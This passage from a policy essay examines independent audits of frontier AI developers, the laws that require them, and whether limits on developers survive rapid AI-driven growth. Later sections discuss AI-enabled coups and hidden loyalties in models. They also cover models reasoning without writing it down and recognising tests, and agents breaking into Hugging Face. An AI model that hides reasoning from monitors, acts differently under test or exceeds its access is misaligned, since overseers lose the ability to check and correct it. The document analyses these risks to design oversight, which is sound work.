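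Outside verification would be harder to fake if auditors examined the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. The company may be using a riskier model internally. It may loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit, so that the version in use is no longer the one the auditors approved. Safe components may be dangerous in combination, and a company that protects its public product well may store its model weights insecurely.

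The four levels differ mainly in how much the auditors have to take on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Example of what an auditor could claim | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal documents, a few interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
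| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, staff in several departments | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, the right to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Collusion; compromised monitoring tools or hardware |
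| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques that no verifier has thought of |

Even a level 1 audit can be useful. METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first audits at that level, led Anthropic to find its own mistake about training. At level 2, auditors rely mostly on evidence they gathered themselves but still assume the areas they sampled are typical. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo would make that assumption harder to justify, because OpenAI selects the staff and the access covers only agreed models and periods.

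Level 3 depends heavily on compute accounting, which checks that a company's records explain what its chips were doing. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips available for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. If its records of training, testing and serving customers add up to 65 million, the auditors would ask about the other 7 million. The chips may have been idle for those hours, or the company may have used them to train a model without telling anyone.

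Brundage and colleagues take the standard for level 4 from arms control, and think it might eventually be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn a bounty for revealing hidden computing. In January 2026 they wrote that level 2 was achievable by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 possibly in 2027 if large investments began soon.

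Two of its proposals that are easier to adopt could help at any level. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Every finding should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and should lapse when those conditions change.

### Choosing, paying and rechecking auditors

Good access doesn't help much if the auditor is afraid of losing the client. This was the problem in Gujarat until the researchers stopped the plants from choosing their own auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. Each leading developer would pay a small share of its investment in general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into a common fund. At that rate, a company investing $100 billion would owe $50 million. An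 independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, $10 million would buy as many as ten audits at level 2, so money need not be the obstacle. The fund would also stop the fee from being a source of pressure, but its assessors would still need an invitation, as METR does. Companies could refuse to invite them and, if the fund were voluntary, could also stop contributing. To prevent both, companies would have to commit several years of payments in advance and agree to admit whichever assessor the fund sent. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, put up the first money. That is a practical way to start, but it could give the companies early influence over the rules.

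A second team can also repeat some of the first team's tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did. If it repeats a random 20%, an auditor who falsified one result would face a 20% chance of having that test repeated. With five false results, the chance that the second team repeats at least one of those tests is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Rechecks are therefore better at catching repeated falsification than a single false result, and they reveal nothing about tests that the first team never ran. For AI, the second team would also have to repeat each test many times, because a model's behaviour varies from one run to the next.

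Employees often know which tests are missing, but they may hesitate to say so after a case like OpenAI's three dismissals. A protected channel would let any employee contact the evaluators without a manager arranging or attending the conversation, and its rules would forbid the company from punishing anyone for using it. Koivula and Tlaie also want a channel for assessors to report attempts to interfere with their work.

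According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 Illinois law protects safety staff who reveal a violation of that law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It might not protect an engineer who told an evaluator that a monitor had been off for a week, because the lapse could be useful evidence without being that dangerous.

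### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators have secrets to protect as well as companies. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty with sets. Let *P*ₘ be what the model's owner wants to hide and *R*ₑ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P*ₑ be what the evaluator wants to hide and *R*ₘ what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlap:

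*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

An evaluator who studies biological weapons may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the company is afraid to let out of its control. The company may want to see the test questions to judge whether they are fair, but the evaluator fears that the company will train the model on them.

Bucknall and colleagues think people have neglected the evaluator's need for privacy. When an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the questions pass through the company's servers, where the company could record them. If the questions end up in training data, the next model may score well from memory. For this reason, testers gave OpenAI's o3 model only the "semi-private" questions from ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and withheld another set.

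The evaluator may need to see the company's training data for a similar reason. GPT-4 impressed researchers by writing code that drew a unicorn, but this would be less impressive if the training data contained many animals drawn in the same code.

A company could also give the evaluator one model to test and sell a different one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model an arbitrary identifier, which reveals nothing about the model's design but lets outsiders see whether two tests concerned the same model. Someone still has to check that the company uses the identifiers honestly. At level 2, auditors would do this by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited model and the one on sale.

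Special hardware could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. The developer loads its encrypted weights, the evaluator loads its encrypted tests, and the enclave releases only the results they agreed to share, with a signed record of which software ran. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this on NVIDIA chips with software from OpenMined, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

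An evaluator using an enclave can get answers only to the questions they thought to ask, which doesn't help if they need to read through incident reports or follow up on a remark made at lunch. For that work, companies can borrow the idea of a "clean team" from mergers, where a few people see the other company's secrets and stay out of any decision where they could exploit them. METR's separate team at Anthropic is a version of this.

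### What would it cost to send the evaluators away?

All these measures work only while the evaluators remain in place. Suppose a developer signs a one-year contract with an evaluator for $2 million. After six months, the evaluator finds that the company's monitors miss a serious kind of misbehaviour. Publishing this finding would cost the company $40 million in delayed sales, and management expects further findings in the remaining six months to cost another $20 million. The table adds one term at a time, in millions of dollars.

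| Term added | Gain from ending the contract | Cost of ending it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: management can end it at once and keep the findings secret | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Sixty days' notice and payment of the full fee | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| The evaluator may publish its findings and announce its dismissal | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| An insurer and two large customers require an evaluation in force | 20 | 35 | −15 |
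| A replacement the company didn't choose takes over the files and finishes the work | 0 | 35 | −35 |

A notice period does almost nothing by itself, because the evaluator spends it finishing a report that management can suppress. If the evaluator can publish, the $40 million finding comes out, and the announcement costs the company another $9 million in goodwill. Losing its insurance and the two customers adds $25 million to the cost. Once a replacement evaluator is on the way, the company no longer gains anything by removing the old one, because the new one will find the same things.

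The terms that reduce what the company gains by dismissing the evaluator matter most when the stakes are high. If the remaining findings threatened $200 million of sales, the company would accept a $35 million loss to dismiss the evaluator, but the replacement evaluator would still deter it. A carefully written contract would also treat obstruction as dismissal, since a company can leave an agreement formally in force while taking six weeks to answer each question.

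A charter clause can take the decision to dismiss an outside reviewer away from management, for instance by requiring independent trustees to approve it. Anthropic's trustees already have a say over who reviews its risk reports, so a say over dismissals would be a modest addition. The clause would offer little protection if it were easy to amend or if the trustees were unwilling to refuse a dismissal.

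Insurers and customers are less certain to push developers to accept audits. Nuclear insurers use an inspector's standards to decide whom to cover, and Koivula and Tlaie hope that AI insurers will offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments. On a premium of $20 million, a 10% discount would pay for an audit at level 2. But insurers prefer losses they can estimate and that don't strike all their clients at once, and some have asked regulators about excluding AI risks from their policies. An insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to insist on an audit of it. Even an insurer that covers AI risks will care only about harms for which the developer could be liable, which is why Koivula and Tlaie also want stronger liability laws.

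Governments could help as buyers. Brundage and colleagues want them to buy only from frontier developers with insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, and to require audits in their contracts, especially in health and defence. But a government can waive its own requirements, and one that has rebuilt its systems around a model may prefer to do that than lose the model.

### What the law requires

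A company and its auditor can't agree to drop an audit that the law requires. But few of the new AI laws require one, and none of the American measures stops developers from choosing their own auditors.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside check that developers must have |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law since September 2026; main rules due by 2028 and 2029 | None, but standards for auditors |
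| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yearly audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code under a binding law | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the US House | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |

Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explains that SB 53 makes large developers describe any third-party evaluations they have had. But a developer that has had none can say so. Earlier California proposals would have required audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

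SB 813 requires a state agency to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organization". Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and the company under assessment may pay. Companies still have a reason to volunteer, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from AI can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Virginia had approved a framework for such organisations five months before SB 813 became law, although the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation.

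AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and will bar anyone not on it from conducting the audits the bill covers. Auditors may not seek a job with the company they are auditing during the audit. An earlier draft in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, which would have protected much better against capture. MLex (2026) quotes policy analyst Justine Gluck, who expects such laws to prepare the way for compulsory audits and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

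Illinois already requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). This duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows.

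The Illinois law bans paying an auditor based on the audit's result, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. Someone may have to decide whether Accenture's business with Anthropic counts as a financial interest. The law's audit section has no rule about dismissing an auditor, so a developer that dislikes a draft could apparently hire another auditor to finish that year's audit. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the $60 million in the example. The audit also checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, which is easier to do if the framework is vague.

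In Europe, the AI Act binds developers of the most capable models, who can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators for models that pose a systemic risk, unless the model resembles one they have already shown to be safe, or they search early and find nobody qualified. The second exception could excuse many developers while evaluators are scarce. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but remains subject to the act.

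The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would do more against both faking and withdrawal. It would require a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, with fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. Developers that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would also need a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would decide how often to report, at least every six months, and would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not object to a bad finding before the government had it.

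Verifiers would also have a strong reason to be frank. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Arthur Andersen's partners in Houston had no comparable reason to report bad news about Enron.

The bill went to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as still pending there in September. It came out of a broader U.S. House of Representatives draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has a section on bringing state laws about model development under federal control. The bill's sponsors want a single national standard, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own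 only if the federal rules included equivalent audits, but Congress could override Illinois's rules with weaker ones.

### Objections to compulsory audits

According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's work. A supporter of the bill told the same panel that businesses depend on audited financial statements. That comparison somewhat supports the Chamber's objection, because AI evaluators lack the accepted rules that Cotra noted in accounting. A better answer is that auditors can establish many useful facts without a mature science of AI risk, such as whether the model they tested is the one on sale, whether a monitor was running, and whether managers followed their own release procedure. The objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, because they would have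 to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody knows how to calculate that.

Deeper access also means more people could leak a secret or lose a laptop. For the yearly audits, both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let companies keep auditors on site and limit their copying and even their note-taking. Restricting notes protects a company's secrets but makes it harder for auditors to check their own work. The federal bill handles this better for the licensed verifiers at the largest developers, because it requires the security rules to be narrow and the verifiers to report any material limit on their access.

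The cost to small companies looks modest. A $600,000 audit would cost the smallest developer that Illinois covers about 0.1% of its yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act covers companies with as little as $50 million in revenue over three years, but only if they also spent $1 billion on AI, and three such audits would cost less than 0.2% of that spending. The thresholds may exempt too many companies, though, because both measures apply only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. A developer that reached dangerous abilities with less computing could escape them. The federal bill lets officials raise that number, but not lower it.

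Capture is harder to address because the profession is so small. Auditors in other industries try not to earn more than 10 or 15% of their fees from one client, which may be impossible with so few frontier developers. Many people with the right skills also own shares in those developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, like the one Congress created after Enron. These rules should reduce financial conflicts of interest, but they would do less about the blind spots shared by a small group of people who trained together.

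Finally, an audit can make people feel safer than they are. The dam at Brumadinho was certified as stable before it collapsed. SB 813 makes California's agency declare that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers will read that declaration. A company could truthfully advertise that it had passed an independent audit even if the auditors had spent three weeks on one model and taken the company's word about the rest. Stating the level of assurance and the expiry date on the first page of the audit report would help. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 seems worth the extra money for those companies, since much of the danger is in internal models that a level 1 audit might never examine.

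## Would the limits hold if a developer became far more powerful?

Today, insurers, customers and a replacement auditor can make it pointless for a developer to dismiss an evaluator. They might not be able to if the developer became many times richer and more capable, because a promise backed by the threat of punishment holds only while others can still punish the developer for breaking it.

### Why growing powers can't promise restraint

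Political scientists have studied this problem as a cause of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger can't make a believable promise about how it will behave later. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint so that they would not attack first. But once Russia had grown stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. The promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war by itself, but thinks it probably made German leaders more willing to risk war.

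In this account, neither side has to be greedy or mistaken about the other. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. People who deal with an AI developer could be in the same position if they expect it to set terms later that they can't refuse.

Reputation doesn't make the promise credible. In Barro and Gordon's model, the government keeps its word because it will need the public's trust again. Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't make them safer, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

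Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in a single step is bigger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In a simple case with patient states, that happens when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where *d* is the share of the prize that a war would destroy, and Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, Δ has to exceed 25 percentage points. A sudden rise of 30 points would therefore lead the declining state to attack now. The same rise spread over five years, at 6 points a year, need not.

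The equivalent of that attack might be a government seizing a developer's data centres while it still could. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states, and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them builds superintelligence. On Powell's reasoning, slower AI progress would help in both cases because it would give the other side time to adjust its terms.

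### When would a limit stop holding?

Suppose a developer would gain 20 and lose 100 by breaking a limit. Each year the gain doubles, because its models can do more, and the loss falls by a fifth, because it needs other people less. After one year it would gain 40 and lose 80, so it still keeps to the limit. After two years it would gain 80 and lose 64, so it breaks the limit.

The gain overtakes the cost when

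20 × 2ᵗ = 100 × 0.8ᵗ

where *t* is the number of years. That happens after about 21 months, even if nobody has changed the contract or become less honest in the meantime.

Doubling the initial penalty to 200 makes the limit last only about nine months longer. Keeping the gain at 20 helps far more. The limit then holds for just over seven years, even if the cost keeps falling by a fifth a year. These rates are invented, but when most of the change comes from a growing gain, it is better to restrict what a developer could do with a breach than to raise the penalty for one.

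Chadefaux (2011) reaches a similar conclusion about states in *Bargaining over power*. In his basic model, shifts in power never lead to war if two states can bargain over the sources of their power as well as over territory. A rising state that gives up weapons or pulls its troops back from the border limits what it will be able to do, so its neighbour has less need to trust it. Chadefaux's examples include the demilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1919 and the European Coal and Steel Community, whose members pooled resources they could have used for war. But German troops marched back into the Rhineland in 1936 and nobody stopped them, so limits on capability also need someone to enforce them.

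Such bargains can also require a developer to give up too much. Chadefaux's basic proof assumes that the means of power, like cannons, have no other use. A developer's chips earn its income, so giving some of them up would mean losing a lot of income as well as power. Third parties can also spoil a bargain, and a developer that accepted less computing power would have to worry about every rival that hadn't.

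Even so, others should ask for control over the developer's capabilities, and not settle for promises about its conduct, while it still needs them. They could cap the growth of its computing power, or hold something it would need in order to profit from breaking the agreement. A regulator could also grant permission to train very large models for short periods, so that the developer has to stop unless the permission is renewed. Parliament used a similar approach with William III's customs revenue, which it granted for months or a few years at a time. In the example, others have 21 months to insist on such limits, after which they would have to rely on the developer's goodwill.

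Fearon argues that a rising state may limit its own strength to avoid provoking an attack while it is still weak enough to lose. A developer might agree to limits for the same reason.

### Who could still punish a developer?

Five groups can restrain an AI company today, and growth would weaken each of them differently.

| Source of restraint | What it can withhold | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
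| Staff | Labour, and silence about what the company is doing | AI that does their work |
| Investors | New money | Profits large enough to pay for growth |
| Customers | Revenue | Reliance on one developer's models, or a developer that earns more by using its models itself |
| Computing suppliers | New chips and data centres | Chips the developer already has, or can design for itself |
| States | Legal permission, access to electricity and, in the end, freedom from force | Reliance on the developer for defence, and officials who can't tell what it is doing |

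Investors are probably the easiest check for a more powerful developer to escape. Anthropic's public shareholders already can't outvote its founders, so the main thing they can still do is refuse to give it more money, which matters less once the company can pay for its own growth.

Chip suppliers have more power over a developer's expansion than over its daily operations. If deliveries stopped, the developer could keep running its existing chips for years. It would fall behind any rival that was still buying, so a cutoff is a serious threat against a single company. But suppliers want to sell chips, and there is little reason to expect them to use the threat unless a government makes them.

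States have the most durable power, since a company has no army and a large data centre is hard to hide, but they have too few people who understand what happens inside one. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing. The US government has the most authority over the leading American developers, but its counterpart to AISI was due to receive only about $10 million for the year.

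These restraints also depend on one another. Regulators, customers and investors often learn about a problem because an employee disclosed it, so they would all find it harder to punish a company with few human employees.

### Could AI replace the people who might refuse?

In 2023 OpenAI's employees had enough power to bring back a chief executive whom the board had fired. They could also use that power against a chief executive, as long as the company can't run without them. In the earlier example, a company kept a safety promise because it would lose 70 through resignations if it broke the promise and gain only 50. If AI could do half of each researcher's work, the company might lose only 35 from the same resignations, and it would break the promise.

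Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take this reasoning much further in *AI-enabled coups*, arguing that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. Davidson, of the research group Forethought, discussed the argument at length with Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody seizes power alone. A coup needs soldiers to carry it out, officials to keep the state running afterwards, and many other people to stand aside. Any of them might refuse, and leaders who fear refusal may never try. But it is easy to exaggerate how often people refuse. Many coups have succeeded because most soldiers and officials waited to see who would win.

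AI would then have to do the work of the people who might refuse. That is easiest to imagine for planning, hacking, surveillance and propaganda, which need only computers. But software can't occupy a parliament building, so until armed forces rely heavily on drones and robots, a company's leaders would still need people with guns. The argument covers company leaders, presidents and generals, but it looks considerably stronger for presidents and generals, who already command armed forces.

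The AI workers would also have to be loyal to the group, even when that meant breaking the law. A developer's leaders could train models to obey them openly, or give the models a hidden loyalty and wait for governments and armies to adopt them. Developers can't yet make models reliably loyal to anyone, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but a coup attempt could still be dangerous. A contributor to the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the leader would have to trust the AI, and couldn't easily use humans to control it because most would oppose the plan. The attempt might therefore make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself.

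Finally, the group would need far better AI than anyone who might stop it. Close rivals make this less likely, but how much less depends on the speed of progress. If ability on some measure doubles every three months, a rival six months behind has a quarter of the leader's ability, but if it doubles every month, the same rival has one sixty-fourth. The argument is most worrying if AI begins to improve itself at close to the second rate and the leading company keeps its best systems to itself. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is a move towards that scenario but still far from it.

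Even with a large lead, a developer would need chips from factories it doesn't own and electricity that a government could cut off. It would also need that government's permission to keep operating. These are strong obstacles to a company openly seizing power, though they would mostly disappear if the head of the government took part. They do less to stop a gradual shift in which the company obeys the law while officials come to rely on it for advice, defence and tax revenue.

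A full coup therefore requires several uncertain things to be true at once. The more modest claim, that AI labour would weaken employees' power to refuse, doesn't depend on an army, a lead over rivals or a hidden loyalty. Nor would AI have to replace the whole staff, since a company could start with the teams most likely to object.

### Models that show less of their reasoning

Somebody also has to notice a breach before it can be punished. Developers commonly have one model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

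Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. In AISI tests reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without showing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier could only manage problems of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out part of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the researchers asked for this, the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

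Many models also recognise tests. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models were far more likely to write that they suspected a test when they were in one particular test than when they were in real use. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the broader problem in its own product, Astra, in a safety report that describes a decline in how well people can monitor it.

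Monitoring still catches problems, and AISI considers it useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's earlier report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews and covered audits before release and investigations after an incident as well as monitoring. On-site access would not help an evaluator if the evidence was never written down.

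In the numerical example, the cost of 100 already included some chance that nobody would notice. If the chance of detection also falls by a fifth each year, the gain from breaking the limit is 40 against a cost of 64 after one year, and 80 against 41 after two. The limit then fails after about 17 months instead of 21. A company's leaders could also lose track of what their models are doing and break a limit without knowing it.

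Outsiders could still check evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes, such as chip purchases, electricity use and the records of training runs. That is a reason to limit computing power, which inspectors can measure, wherever a limit on a model's intentions would be hard to check.

### Requiring consent in advance

Some safeguards don't depend on anyone punishing a breach later. Nuclear missile crews work under a two-person rule, so no officer can launch a weapon alone. Developers could similarly require the consent of several parties before anyone runs one of their most capable models, copies its weights or changes its training.

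Cryptographers have known how to split a secret like this since 1979. The developer encrypts the weights with a key, which is a number. A computer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and gives each key holder one point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Curves that need more points to define them allow other rules, such as requiring any three of five holders.

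Suppose each of five holders has a 20% chance of going along with an abuse. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three agree is about 6%. If the chief executive picked all five, they may well agree together, and the chance rises back towards 20%. The protection depends almost entirely on who the holders are, much as the English Crown's creditors depended on who sat in Parliament.

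Stopping a model should be easier than starting one. Any holder might be able to halt it for a day, in case something has gone badly wrong. A longer stop should need more votes, because otherwise one holder could threaten to switch off a hospital's systems to get their way.

The scheme's weak point is that the developer could copy the model's weights. A developer normally has them unencrypted while training a new model, and a single copy on other computers would defeat the scheme. The rule would therefore have to cover the chips from before training began. Anthropic and AISI's trial of sealed hardware used only small systems, so a lot of engineering remains.

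A developer can train a model to refuse to help anyone seize power, and the model can then refuse without waiting for a court or regulator to act. But anyone who can retrain the model can remove that restraint, so requiring consent to change a model matters as much as requiring consent to run it.

Governments are the obvious candidates to share control, since they have legal authority and, in democracies, answer to voters. But this could merely move power from a company to a president. A president who could direct a frontier model would have soldiers as well as AI labour, which is closer to what a coup needs than anything a company has.

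The risk is smaller if the government can only say no. The power to block a training run doesn't let an official use the model to spy on opponents. A veto still gives the official leverage, because a company may do a lot to get its product approved.

A safer arrangement would give keys to people who don't answer to the same person. The holders might be the developer, a regulator, a trustee appointed by a court, an outside evaluator and an allied country's safety institute. A president would have the least control over the foreign institute and would therefore be most reluctant to accept it.

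A government's promise to use its key only as a veto would have the weakness that Fearon described. AI could replace soldiers and tax officials as well as engineers, and a state that needed fewer of these people would have less to fear from breaking its word. The other holders would need to have their keys before then, and the state would have to be unable to use the model without those keys.
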